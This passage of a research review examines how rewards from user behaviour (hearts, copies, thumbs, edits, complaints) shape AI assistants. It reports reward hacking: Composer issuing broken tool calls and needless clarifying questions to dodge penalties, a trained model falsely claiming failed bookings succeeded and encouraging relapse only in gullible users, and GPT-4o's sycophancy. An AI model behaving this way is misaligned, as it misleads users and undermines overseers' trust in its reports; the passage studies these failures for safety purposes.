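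The goodbyes are the clearest example of reward hacking, but they probably explain little of the 28% increase in hearts. They appeared in about 2 more messages per 100, and if those messages earned hearts at twice the usual rate, they would raise the total by about 2%. Most of the increase presumably came from the warmer tone, which is harder to call a fault because a kind answer may be better for someone having a bad day.

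Han and colleagues found that their heart model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones. It also sometimes penalised valid refusals, because users rarely give refusals a heart. Filtering such examples out of the training data helped only slightly, so the researchers relied on the safety reward to compensate.

These results support premise 4, although the choice of signal made the outcome likely. If a reward barely separates true answers from false ones, a model can increase it almost only by changing its tone. Each of the three reward models also had its own set of prompts, so responses to the hearts prompts received no helpfulness score that could offset the reward for an unnecessary goodbye. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, which they expect would still allow a farewell when the user is leaving.

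### Rewards for keeping people talking

If rewarding hearts teaches an assistant to end conversations, rewarding replies should teach it to prolong them. An early experiment, *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang, Roller and colleagues, 2023), found signs of this using 3.1 million messages that Meta's BlenderBot chatbot had sent to the public in 2022 and early 2023. The researchers had the chatbot write 20 candidate replies at each turn and used a classifier to pick the one most likely to get a particular reaction, without retraining the chatbot itself.

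| Replies chosen to get | Controversial | Unfriendly | People preferred the new reply / the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| No particular reaction (original chatbot) | 17% | 9% | – |
| Any response | 24.5% | 12.5% | 32% / 33% |
| A response of at least 20 words | 17% | 12.5% | 43% / 31% |
| A joyful response of at least five words | 8.5% | 6% | 36.5% / 27% |

The chatbot BlenderBot became more provocative but no better liked when its replies were chosen to get any kind of response. Choosing replies to get joyful responses made it milder and better liked. The researchers caution that a chatbot that avoids controversy may also avoid serious subjects, such as a user's anger at an injustice. The percentages are weak evidence about today's assistants because BlenderBot had only 3 billion parameters and GPT-3.5 judged which replies were controversial or unfriendly.

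Meta has since reported on several of these signals in *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes 15 versions of the model behind its AI characters, an entertainment product on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team tried to predict hearts, thumbs-up, thumbs-down, written feedback, and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes. The signals remained noisy even after heavy filtering. In the end, the team used only continuation and thumbs-up, and only to select examples for the model to imitate. The main reward came from trained annotators. The team considers it an open question how to use such signals well in reinforcement learning.

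They also tracked the length of responses and their use of lists and emojis, so that training wouldn't reward these for their own sake. Even so, engagement per active user fell by 2.9% when Meta released version 12. The reward model had preferred that version to its predecessor on 70.7% of prompts from real users, well above the usual 50% to 65%, but on only 43.7% of prompts from internal testers. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning. Annotators supplied most of the reward for version 12, so the failure isn't evidence against behavioural signals in particular.

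### When Cursor's autocomplete should stay silent

Unlike a chatbot, an autocomplete tool doesn't have to respond. Tab, a feature of Cursor's code editor, predicts a programmer's next change and displays it if the model is confident enough. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) explains how the company trained Tab on which suggestions users accepted and rejected.

Copilot had dealt with unwanted suggestions by adding a filter. According to an outside analysis that they cite, a separate small model scored each situation and hid the suggestion if the score was below 15%. Cursor instead trained the Tab model itself to hold back, using these illustrative rewards:

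- 0.75 if the user accepts the suggestion;
- −0.25 if the user rejects it;
- 0 if the model shows nothing.

If the user would accept with probability p, the average reward for showing the suggestion is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%. Below that, showing nothing earns more. At exactly 25%, each acceptance balances three rejections. In general, if an acceptance earns a and a rejection costs b, showing the suggestion pays when:

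p > b / (a + b)

A developer can therefore set the threshold by changing the penalty. Doubling the penalty to 0.5 would raise the threshold to 40%, and removing the penalty would lower it to zero, so any suggestion with some chance of acceptance would be worth showing. Cursor's real reward is more complicated because it also depends on a suggestion's size and on jumps to other parts of the code.

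Cursor trains the model with a policy gradient, which adjusts it in the direction given by:

gradient of average reward = average of [reward × gradient of log P(action)]

An action is either a suggestion or the decision to show nothing, and P is the probability the current model assigns to it. Accepted suggestions become more likely and rejected ones less likely, each in proportion to its reward. The formula works only if the actions come from the model being trained, so Cursor has to keep releasing new versions and collecting reactions to them. Each round takes an hour and a half to two hours. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, which supplies enough data.

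The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, but users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). For example, if the old model made 100 suggestions and users accepted 30, the new one would make 79 and users would still accept about 30. Rejections would fall from 70 to about 49. Programmers got about as much code that they wanted, with fewer interruptions.

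This is the clearest case of a behavioural reward making a model produce less ready-to-use material. It also helped users, at least if the accepted suggestions were as good as before, which Jackson and colleagues don't report. The threshold depends on the chance of acceptance. A subtly wrong suggestion that 40% of users would accept therefore gets an average reward of 0.15, while a correct but unfamiliar one that 20% would accept gets -0.05.

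### How Composer learned to avoid edits

Cursor also makes Composer, an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code for programmers. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a similar training process that can produce a new version every five hours. Cursor runs each version through its standard tests before release. In a live comparison using Composer 1.5, the new version's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. It also responded about 10% faster, which may have contributed to users' satisfaction.

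Training also produced two unwanted behaviours in Composer. The first involved tool calls, the structured commands an agent uses to open a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any example containing an invalid call. Composer then learned to make invalid calls when it was likely to fail at a task, because a discarded example could never earn a negative reward.

Training can encourage broken calls even when it ignores them. When most valid attempts at a hard task fail, a policy gradient makes each of them less likely. Probabilities have to add up to one, so broken calls become more likely. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

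The second habit looked more like good behaviour. Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because part of its reward came from the edits it made and it could not be penalised for code it didn't write. The share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor does want Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward made asking the safe choice even when the request was clear.

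A simple version of the reward reproduces this. Suppose a good edit earns 1, a bad one earns −1 and a question earns 0. An edit with a 40% chance of being good averages −0.2, so the agent asks a question, even when the instructions are clear. If each unnecessary question earned −0.4, the agent would make the edit, because −0.2 is better than −0.4. Cursor says it noticed the fall in edits through monitoring and changed the reward, but it does not publish the new values.

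The direction of the change in these products depended on what was penalised and what was free:

| Reward | What earns reward | What costs reward | What costs nothing | Effect on usable output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tab | Accepted suggestions | Rejected suggestions | Showing nothing | Fewer suggestions, about as many accepted |
| Composer before the fixes | Good edits | Bad edits | Questions and broken tool calls | Fewer edits |
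| A simple copy reward | Copied text | Nothing | Text that nobody copies | More text to copy, if the same logic holds |

A reward of 1 for a copy and 0 for everything else favours adding copyable text whenever there is any chance that a user will copy it. Suppose someone asks whether to complain to a colleague, and 10% of such users would copy a draft message if the assistant supplied one. Adding the draft earns an average reward of 0.1, so training would favour including it in every answer to this question. If the developer also subtracted 0.25 for each draft that the user didn't copy, the average would be 0.1 − 0.25 × 0.9, or about −0.13, and training would favour leaving the draft out. It would still favour including a draft when more than 20% of users would copy it.

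Premise 4 implies that a copy reward would fill answers with code blocks and drafts only if unwanted material goes unpenalized. A penalty could prevent this clutter, but too large a penalty would suppress drafts that people want, and the assistant would not learn from any such penalty whether complaining is a good idea.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with when real people use the product. A model that cheats in a simulation scores higher, while real users object, so each hack in effect becomes a bug report. The argument is persuasive for failures that users can see, such as an agent that stops editing. It is much less persuasive for a bug that looks fine and stays in the code for months, because such a bug would raise the number of kept edits.

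A single reward for a long session also gives little indication of which step went wrong. For Composer 2.5, a later version, Cursor therefore added written feedback on particular faults, such as a bad tool call or a confusing explanation.

### ChatGPT's reward for thumbs

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it markedly more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April, three days after completing the release. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

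The longer account OpenAI published on 2 May makes the cause less certain. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and the new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down. Each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It thinks the thumbs data probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

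A small change in weights can have this effect. As an invented example, suppose a frank answer scores 0.5 higher than a flattering one on the primary reward but 1 point lower on the thumbs reward. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the frank answer's combined reward is 0.35 higher. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it is 0.1 lower. Suppose also that the two answers started out equally likely and that β, the strength of the penalty for drift, is 0.1. An ideally trained model would then give the frank answer about 33 times as often as the flattering one in the first case, and the flattering answer about 2.7 times as often as the frank one in the second. A useful signal could therefore change an assistant's character without anyone intending it.

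OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would block future releases over such problems even when A/B tests looked good.

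The A/B test relied partly on the same kind of evidence as the training, which may be why it did not reveal a problem. If people like flattery, both a reward based on thumbs ratings and a test that counts those ratings will favour it. A company that trained and tested a model on how often users copied its answers would have the same blind spot.

The episode is weaker evidence about the thumbs reward itself, because OpenAI has not published a comparison with and without it. It also concerns agreement with users rather than ease of use. ChatGPT's answers became worse, but OpenAI does not report that they became easier to copy.

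### Simulated users with exploitable feedback

Unlike OpenAI's account, an experiment can isolate the effect of the feedback. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on approval from users simulated by other language models. After each batch of conversations, they made well-rated responses more likely and badly rated ones less likely, then repeated this with the new model.

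In one setting, a user asks the assistant to make a booking, such as a flight, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Simulated users tended to rate the assistant badly when it admitted the error, and within a few rounds it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. This is an extreme case of premise 3, since the user can't check the claim before giving feedback.

The researchers then used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The assistant stopped lying about bookings, but learned to talk users out of them, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Like Composer's clarifying questions, this avoided a penalty for failure and could pass for helpfulness, so a developer who looked only for the most obvious misconduct would have missed both.

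In another setting, users described a harmful temptation, such as going back to drugs, and only 2% of them rewarded encouragement. The model learned to recognise that 2% from details of their character and encouraged them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Mixing standard safety examples into the training data did little to prevent this, even when they made up three-quarters of it. The trained models scored about the same as before on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, because those tests rarely contained the cues that triggered the behaviour.

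An obvious objection is that the researchers instructed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour in some circumstances. They also made the vulnerable users openly gullible at first, although the models still targeted these users when the researchers removed that description. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that they have no experiments with real people and that one of their four settings is unrealistic. The study shows what training does if some users reward bad behaviour, but it doesn't measure how many users do so. The same effects appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but all of these models are small by current standards.

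The result about the 2% matters most for copy-based rewards. An average over all users can look good while an assistant treats one group badly. If people who never check code copy whatever they get, an assistant that can recognise them from their messages could learn to give them quick, unsafe commands while still giving careful programmers something better.

### The missing experiment on copies

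No published experiment seems to have trained a general assistant on real copy events and then measured both the format and the correctness of its answers, though several come close.

Wang and colleagues, whose ImplicitRM method corrects for missing copies, simulated the copies and tested the trained assistants only on safety. *MemoryBench* (2025), a benchmark for systems that learn from feedback over time, also simulates copying. It makes a copy four times as likely as a "like" on tasks with long outputs and impossible on tasks with short ones. Those settings may be reasonable, but an assistant trained on them would learn the designers' assumptions about copying rather than users' habits.

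Chang and colleagues trained eight small models on preferences predicted from people's mouse movements, rather than from copying. When GPT-4.1-mini compared the models' answers from before and after this training, it rated the later ones better in 54% of comparisons and the earlier ones better in 42%. The later answers were also about 11% shorter, so a reward based on behaviour need not lead to padding. But training on workers' stated preferences shortened answers by almost as much, which suggests that the mouse data was not the main reason. The researchers did not measure correctness separately or count lists and code blocks.

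*PushGen* (2025) describes a system that writes phone notifications about videos. Mentioning a celebrity or a specific number often raises clicks substantially, so the researchers decided against reinforcement learning on clicks, which they concluded could lead the model to invent such details. Instead, they trained the generator by imitation and used a click-based reward model only to choose among its texts. In a live test, the notifications that the system rewrote got 14% more clicks. The paper does not report how often the model invented details.

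A direct test would train separate versions of the same assistant, one rewarded when users copy its answers, one rewarded for correctness and one given a reward unrelated to either. The last would show how much of any change came from training itself. Researchers would then count code blocks, unrequested drafts, caveats and clarifying questions, and reviewers who did not know which version wrote each answer would check for errors. Some prompts, such as the student's faulty proof, would have to be ones where the best answer contains nothing to copy. Repeating the training with and without a penalty for uncopied drafts would also help, since Cursor's experience suggests that the penalty could reverse the result.

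Companies with large chat products already have most of what this would require. A university could run a smaller version by paying volunteers to use an assistant for their own work and logging what they copied, much as Chang and colleagues logged mouse movements.

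## Candid answers and ready-to-send advice

Suppose someone is angry with their sister about their late mother's house and asks an assistant for a message to send her tonight. The assistant could write the message, write it with a warning above it, advise against sending anything yet, or ask what the user hopes will happen next. Only the first two responses give the user a message to copy.

Under a copy reward, the warning lowers the average reward only if some users heed it. Suppose 40 of every 100 users would copy the draft if it came without the warning, and the warning persuades 10 of them to wait. The average reward falls from 0.4 to 0.3. With β at 0.1, ideal training then multiplies the odds of leaving the warning out by about 2.7. The more people a warning stops, the more it lowers the reward, whether or not they were right to stop.

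A copy-based reward gives no credit for advice like "Don't send it yet", even if the user is grateful for it the next morning. A question may lead to a better draft that the user copies, but the question gets no reward if the developer credits only the copied response. If the developer credits every turn in a conversation that ends with a copy, the question is rewarded, but so is everything else the assistant wrote before the copy. Meta's heart model penalised some valid refusals, but a reward can also encourage too much restraint, as Composer's evasive questions show.

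### Useful doubt and needless hedging

Users have good reason to dislike many caveats. An assistant that adds "I may be wrong" to every answer doesn't help them decide which answers to check. Caveats are useful when they appear more often on wrong answers than on right ones, and when the user can act on them, for example by checking a figure or waiting a day.

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, tested how much well-placed doubt helps. People played a 50-round trivia game about obscure capital cities with an imaginary AI called Marvin. In each round they could rely on Marvin's answer, gaining a point if it was right and losing one if it was wrong, or say they would look it up later, for no points. Half the answers were wrong, so always relying on Marvin would score zero. In the version where Marvin sounded sure of every right answer and unsure of every wrong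 one, a perfect player could score 25, and players made the right choice 97% of the time.

In a second version, Marvin sounded sure of five wrong answers early in the game. Players' accuracy averaged 76% in the miscalibrated rounds and only 86% in the later ones, when Marvin's wording was reliable again. In a third version, Marvin instead sounded unsure of five right answers. Accuracy fell further, to 66%, but then recovered to 98%. Needless doubt therefore lowered accuracy more at first, but the effect of false confidence lasted longer. Each version had only 25 players, so these figures are rough.

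*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which people accepted 59% of an AI's wrong answers when these carried no hedge. When the researchers added hedges to all the wrong answers and no others, people accepted only 34% of them, while acceptance of right answers did not change significantly. A reward based on acceptance would train the assistant to drop these useful hedges. With β at 0.1, a gap of 25 percentage points multiplies the odds of the unhedged version by about 12.

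Hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty were less useful. The AI flagged 42 answers, 13 of which were right. Acceptance fell by about 16 points on the errors it flagged and 18 points on right answers overall, but neither change was statistically significant. People were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones with the hedges than without them.

### How raters and reward models treat doubt

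Zhou and colleagues also checked four public datasets of human feedback for a bias against uncertainty. Expressions of uncertainty appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of preferred ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts, so raters favoured plain statements over both hedged and emphatic ones. The differences are small, and some of the uncertain texts may have been rejected because they were wrong.

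A reward model trained on these datasets reacted much more strongly. When it scored only the opening of an answer, such as "I think it's", plain openings averaged 4.03, those expressing certainty 0.82 and those expressing doubt −1.86. Correctness could not explain the gap because no answer followed the openings. However, reward models rarely score such fragments.

Readers treat a plain statement as a confident one. When people saw only Marvin's opening words, they relied on plain statements about 90% of the time, about as often as they relied on "I'm certain". They chose to look up about 90% of the answers that opened with doubt. A reward that favours plain statements therefore favours answers that sound confident to readers.

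Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found a similar bias with numerical confidence ratings. When they attached different ratings out of 10 to identical answers, reward models consistently gave a higher score to the version with the higher rating, even when the answer was bad. Models trained on human feedback also stated high confidence more often than they had before that training.

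One of their two remedies further trains the reward model to favour high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. The other changes the reward during training:

r = r₀ + 2(r₀ − m)(s − 0.5)

Here r₀ is the reward model's score for the answer without its confidence rating, m is a running average of recent scores, and s is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. If an answer scores one point above average, stating 90% confidence adds 0.8 to the reward. If it scores one point below average, stating 90% subtracts 0.8 and stating 10% adds 0.8.

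Both remedies brought stated confidence closer to actual accuracy. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model tested on school mathematics, the first cut the average gap by 6.44 points and raised accuracy by 2.73 points. But the second remedy depends on r₀ being a fair guide to quality. If r₀ were based on copying, the formula would reward confidence in whatever users were likely to copy.

Newer reward models still penalise doubt. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested four of them, including one that led a public ranking, along with the older model that Zhou and colleagues had examined. They compared "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X". They argue that a reward model capable of the task should rank the possible answers in this order:

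1. a right answer stated directly;
2. a right answer with doubt;
3. a wrong answer with doubt;
4. a wrong answer stated directly.

When the right answer expressed doubt, the models' accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. On school mathematics, the top-ranked model scored a direct wrong answer above a hedged right one in about 73% of cases. Adding doubt to a wrong answer also lowered that model's score for it more than 99% of the time.

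Fein and colleagues largely removed this penalty. They measured how each model's internal activity differed, on average, between answers that expressed doubt and direct ones, then subtracted that component before calculating the score. Average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%. After the correction, the models still favoured direct wording on questions they could answer, and mostly favoured doubt on those they got wrong.

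The same approach did not stop reward models penalising disagreement with the user. The researchers took questions where the reward model scored the right answer highest, then added the user's own guess to each one. When the guess was wrong, the five models still favoured agreeing with the user between 24% and 63% of the time. Attempts to reduce this also reduced agreement with users who were right, or had other drawbacks. A developer may therefore find it easier to stop a reward model penalising uncertainty than to stop it penalising disagreement.

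A reward model that scores expressions of uncertainty lower does not always make the assistant trained with it sound more confident. Lamparth and colleagues trained an assistant with the top-ranked reward model that Fein and colleagues tested, and the assistant's stated confidence rose only when they also penalised length. Still, *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Ulmer and others, which found that models tended to favour helpfulness and decisiveness over expressing uncertainty. It also cites work by Eikema and others in which fine-tuning improved models' hedging, so this tendency can be changed.

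### Messages that users sent and regretted

Personal advice is harder to study because it has no answer key. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 by whether they could lead users to believe false things, adopt value judgments that were not their own, or act against their values. The third category covers users who let Claude make decisions or write messages that ought to express what they care about.

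A first model filtered out conversations where the question barely came up, such as coding help, and a second rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. On a test set, more than 95% of the second model's ratings were within one level of a human's. Agreement within one level is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, and Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

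Severe cases were rare. Anthropic estimates that they occurred in roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Rates varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three distortions, compared with under 1% for software development.

Sharma and colleagues analysed about 13,000 conversations with moderate or severe potential in the third category to see how users handed over their actions. In the most common pattern, complete scripting, Claude wrote a ready-to-use message or plan on a matter involving the user's values, and the user appeared to adopt it unchanged. Personal relationships were the most common subject. In one group of conversations, users asked for romantic messages over 50 to 100 exchanges or more, and Claude supplied the wording, the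 emojis and the number of hours to wait before sending. In another, users replied "perfect" or "I'll send this" and came back for the next step. A copy log would probably have recorded many of these exchanges as successes.

In about 50 cases, people sent romantic interests, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached them on. Many expressed regret straight away, with remarks such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Some messages led to rejection, blocking or a worse conflict.

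Signs that users had acted against their values appeared in 0.018% of all conversations, or about 270, which is roughly 2% of the number with moderate or severe potential in this category. The true figure is probably higher, because the researchers saw each conversation in isolation, and someone who regrets a message the next day may never mention it to Claude. But regret does not prove that Claude's draft caused the trouble, since a message the user wrote alone might have gone just as badly.

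### Approval before and after acting

Sharma and colleagues then examined a separate sample of 563,612 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. About 80% of the ratings were thumbs-up. Conversations with signs of distortion compared with that average as follows:

| Type of conversation | Approval |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, value judgments or actions | Above average for all three |
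| Signs that the user had adopted false beliefs | Above average |
| Signs that the user had adopted value judgments that were not their own | Below average |
| Signs that the user had acted against their values | Below average |

The low approval in the last two rows is partly a result of the method, because the classifier often relied on expressions of regret to identify these cases. The high approval for false beliefs is more informative. Someone who has come to believe in a conspiracy sees nothing to complain about, so the ratings do not reflect the harm. Premise 3 applies here too, since users cannot mark down an error they have not noticed.

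The finding about potential fits what OpenAI suspected of thumbs ratings after GPT-4o became sycophantic, but it has limits. Each rating covers a whole conversation, so a thumbs-up may reflect help that came before the questionable advice. The researchers also could not see whether the same user would have liked a more restrained response just as much. People choose when to give ratings, and may do so mainly when a conversation goes unusually well or badly. Differences between topics don't seem to explain the result, since the pattern was consistent across domains.

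Users may also give a thumbs-up to an answer they have little reason to copy, such as one that calls their partner a narcissist. A break-up script gives them text to send. Compared with thumbs ratings, a copy reward would therefore probably favour scripts more and flattery less.

### What a trained preference model favours

Developers rarely train on raw approval alone, so Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which is a reward model trained on preferences. Anthropic had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The researchers generated 3,600 conversations in which an assistant might distort the user's beliefs, values or actions, and kept the 360 where this was most likely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each, and another model judged which answers supported the distortion.

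The researchers then picked the answer that the preference model scored highest out of N candidates. The larger N is, the more the model's scores determine which answers are chosen, so the share of distorting answers would rise with N if the model tended to score them higher than other answers, and fall if it scored them lower. The share changed little. The preference model did not show the strong lean towards distorting answers that the thumbs ratings suggest, but it did little to filter them out.

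The judging was noisy. Some answers received different verdicts for no apparent reason, and others gave the same advice but differed in whether they added a phrase such as "you know best". This matters because the preference model scored the more directive answer higher in all four of the paper's sample pairs.

In one pair, a tired user with a report due at 5pm had not eaten and asked the assistant to "just decide for me". The answer that scored 0.84 said to eat at once, take a short break and then work for 45 minutes. The other, which scored −0.14, also advised eating first, but added that the user knew their own situation best and asked what sounded more doable. Sharma and colleagues class the first answer as disempowering, but it is hard to see the harm in telling a hungry person to eat when they have asked for a decision. Asking the user to choose looks more like the needless hedging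 that users dislike.

Another pair better illustrates useful restraint. A user had polished a text to a roommate about late utility payments, then wondered whether to send it at all. The higher-scoring answer (1.03) told them to send it. The other (0.63) also leaned towards speaking up, but asked what they feared the roommate might do. The user's reply could reveal a good reason to wait. The researchers selected these pairs as illustrations, so the pairs don't show how often the preference model favours either kind of answer.

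### The case for writing the draft

Anthropic replies that the vast majority of AI's influence in personal matters is helpful and often empowering. It also points out that Claude was not pushing these scripts on users, who asked for them, often repeatedly, and usually accepted them with little resistance. Sharma and colleagues likewise say that deferring to someone else is not harmful in itself, but becomes harmful if it leads people to false beliefs or to judgments and actions that don't fit their values.

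The study's figures partly support this reply. More than 99% of the conversations had less than moderate potential to distort the user's actions. But many of the conversations were about coding or schoolwork, so the figure doesn't show how often a draft message to a partner or parent goes wrong. The study also doesn't report how many users asked for personal messages, sent them and were glad they did.

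A draft helps many people act on their values. A tenant may know exactly what they want from a landlord but struggle to write it in a second language. An employee who has decided to resign needs the email and would find it tiresome to be asked whether they are sure. An assistant would serve these users worse if it refused to write for them or added long reflections on autonomy to each draft.

The message to the sister could belong with these cases. If the user has thought it over and wants to propose a date for selling the house, copying the draft is reasonable evidence that it says what they mean. If they are still furious, the copy may show only that the draft matched their mood. An assistant can often handle both situations by writing the message and adding a line above it, such as "This accuses her of lying. Do you want to say that tonight?"

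## Rewards based on what happens after a response is used

Someone who copies a draft message to their sister while furious with her will be a better judge of it the next morning. The main proposed remedy for copy and click rewards is therefore to wait and reward an answer based on what happens after the user copies it or clicks.

How long developers would have to wait to see a mistake's effects depends on the mistake. Suppose the owner of an online shop asks for a command that backs up the shop's data every night and keeps the last seven days of backups. The assistant's command creates files ending in `.tar.gz` but deletes only old files ending in `.tar`, so it never deletes any backups. For the first week it behaves like a correct command, because no backup is old enough to delete. After a month the disk is full and the shop stops taking orders.

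### Whether the text or code survives

The simplest later signal is whether the code is still in place, which a product can check after an hour or a day, or when a team merges the code (adds it to the main version of the project). GitHub and Cursor already reward code that programmers keep. In RealHumanEval, whether code survived over a minute matched time savings better than whether programmers accepted it.

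Waiting before assigning a reward gives people time to find faults. Suppose programmers accept 100 suggestions, of which 20 are wrong. Eight of the wrong ones fail when first run, and tests or reviewers catch another six before the merge. Programmers also remove some correct code when they reorganise their work or drop features.

| When the product checks | Correct suggestions left | Wrong suggestions left | Share that is wrong |
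|---|---|---|---|
| At acceptance | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| After an hour | 76 | 12 | 14% |
| At the merge | 70 | 6 | 8% |
| A month later | 60 | 5 | 8% |

Waiting until a suggestion is merged removes most of the errors. Waiting another month removes one more wrong suggestion but also ten correct ones, so the longer delay mostly adds noise.

Some wrong suggestions remain in the code because nobody has looked at them. An unused function can stay for years, since it never fails and nobody has a reason to delete it. Tangled code may also survive because programmers are afraid to change it. Whether code is merged is a stronger check than how long it stays, but a reviewer who approves a 300-line change may not have read every line.

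A code editor can track what happens to a file, but a chat website usually can't track text after the user pastes it elsewhere. Persistence, like copying, has nothing to measure when the best answer is "step 3 of your proof fails".

### What users change

Edits carry more information than survival, because they show what the user wanted instead. Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024), in *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*, treat each edited version as better than the draft and train the model to prefer it. They don't assume that the edited version is ideal, only that users improve drafts on average. Formally, each edit satisfies:

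R(edited) − R(draft) ≥ α × [R(best) − R(draft)] − ξ

R is the value of a response to the user, and α is the share of the possible improvement that the edit is supposed to achieve. If the draft is worth 4, the edited version 7 and the best possible response 10, then α can be as high as 0.5. The slack term, ξ, allows for edits that fall short or make the draft worse. Tucker and colleagues prove that the model's average shortfall from the best response is at most:

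(average ξ + average loss of the preference learner) / α

More data can reduce the learner's loss but not the average slack. If users regularly delete a warning they needed, the guarantee weakens by the same amount however many edits the developer collects.

Having real people edit responses interactively would have been too expensive, so the researchers simulated the edits with an expert model already trained on each task. In the main version, the expert wrote up to five alternatives to the draft and returned the one that was better than the draft by the smallest margin. GPT-4 then compared each trained model with the model it started from. For summaries of Reddit posts, it preferred the model trained on these edits 67% of the time, and the model trained on choices between two of its own responses 56% of the time. For a general assistant, the figures were 59% and 54%.

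These results probably overstate how useful real edits would be, because the expert could write things that the learning model could not, while a hurried user who fixes two words adds much less. However, a variant in which the expert rewrote only the last five tokens of a summary also worked.

The method tolerated many mistakes. In one version, the share of "improvements" that were worse than the draft rose above 35% for summaries and 45% for the assistant, but the win rates barely changed. Most of these mistakes were probably small, since they arose when the draft was already hard to beat and the expert returned its best alternative. The test provides little evidence about how the method handles mistakes that all go in the same direction, such as users deleting warnings.

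*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to train a model from one log of edits. A developer can teach the model to imitate the edited text, to prefer it to the draft, or to write drafts that need few changes. The third method uses an edit cost, such as the number of small pieces of text the user inserted, deleted or replaced. In tests with simulated users, the best results came from training several models with different methods and then switching between them according to how much editing their drafts needed.

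The methods treat an untouched draft differently. Tucker and colleagues usually make no update when the simulated user finds no way to improve the draft, so only people who change something affect the training. That should help, because participants who edited what they pasted were more careful in the experiment with planted errors. An edit cost gives an untouched draft a perfect score of zero, whether or not the user checked it.

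Edit cost also comes close to measuring copyability directly, since it rewards text that people use unchanged. Suppose the assistant could give the shop owner either the faulty backup command, which the owner can use unchanged, or a correct one in which the owner must replace three pieces of text with a folder name. With β at 1, ideal training multiplies the odds of the faulty command by exp(3), or about 20.

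### What users write next

In a follow-up message, users can complain about an answer they never copied, such as an explanation of a proof. They can also report what happened when they tried an answer.

Liu and colleagues, who found that praise was a poor guide, also tested whether a model could learn more from complaints. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to prompts that had led to complaints, giving it either the original prompt alone or the prompt and the complaint. They then trained two small open models on 20,000 of these answers at a time. The results below use data from WildChat, a public log of conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-4 scored the trained models on short questions (MT-Bench) and on longer, more complex ones (WildBench). The two benchmarks use different scales.

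| Training answers | Vicuna, short | Vicuna, complex | Mistral, short | Mistral, complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random prompts, no complaint used | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| Prompts that drew complaints, complaint ignored | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| Prompts that drew complaints, complaint used | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint gave the best scores on short questions and the worst on complex ones. Mistral's fall from 51.7 to 31.8 is far larger than the variation between training runs. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained this way learns to guess what users want but have not said. This helps with a vague request for a chart, where the user probably wants the axes labelled, but it can make the model follow long, precise requests less closely.

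The complaints were also hard to find. When GPT-4o-mini labelled every turn of a conversation, it recognised only about 36% of the messages that contained feedback. But few complaints were about refusals, which made up less than 3% of responses and were about as common before complaints as elsewhere. Rewards based on complaints may therefore discourage this kind of candour less than rewards based on praise or hearts do.

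Alibaba's Qwen Team got better results with programmers. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes how the team collected about 125,000 conversations between the company's senior engineers and a coding assistant. A language model labelled each reply as positive, neutral or negative, and had to quote the reply as evidence. It also judged whether the engineer's evaluation was fair. If an engineer rejected work that followed the instructions, the model labelled the reply "negative" but "unreasonable", and developers could give it less weight or leave it out.

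Few complaints needed this treatment. The labelling model labelled 98.9% of all evaluations reasonable and flagged about 0.8% of the negative ones as unfair to the assistant. More than half of the complaints were about errors in carrying out the task, and about a fifth were about misunderstandings.

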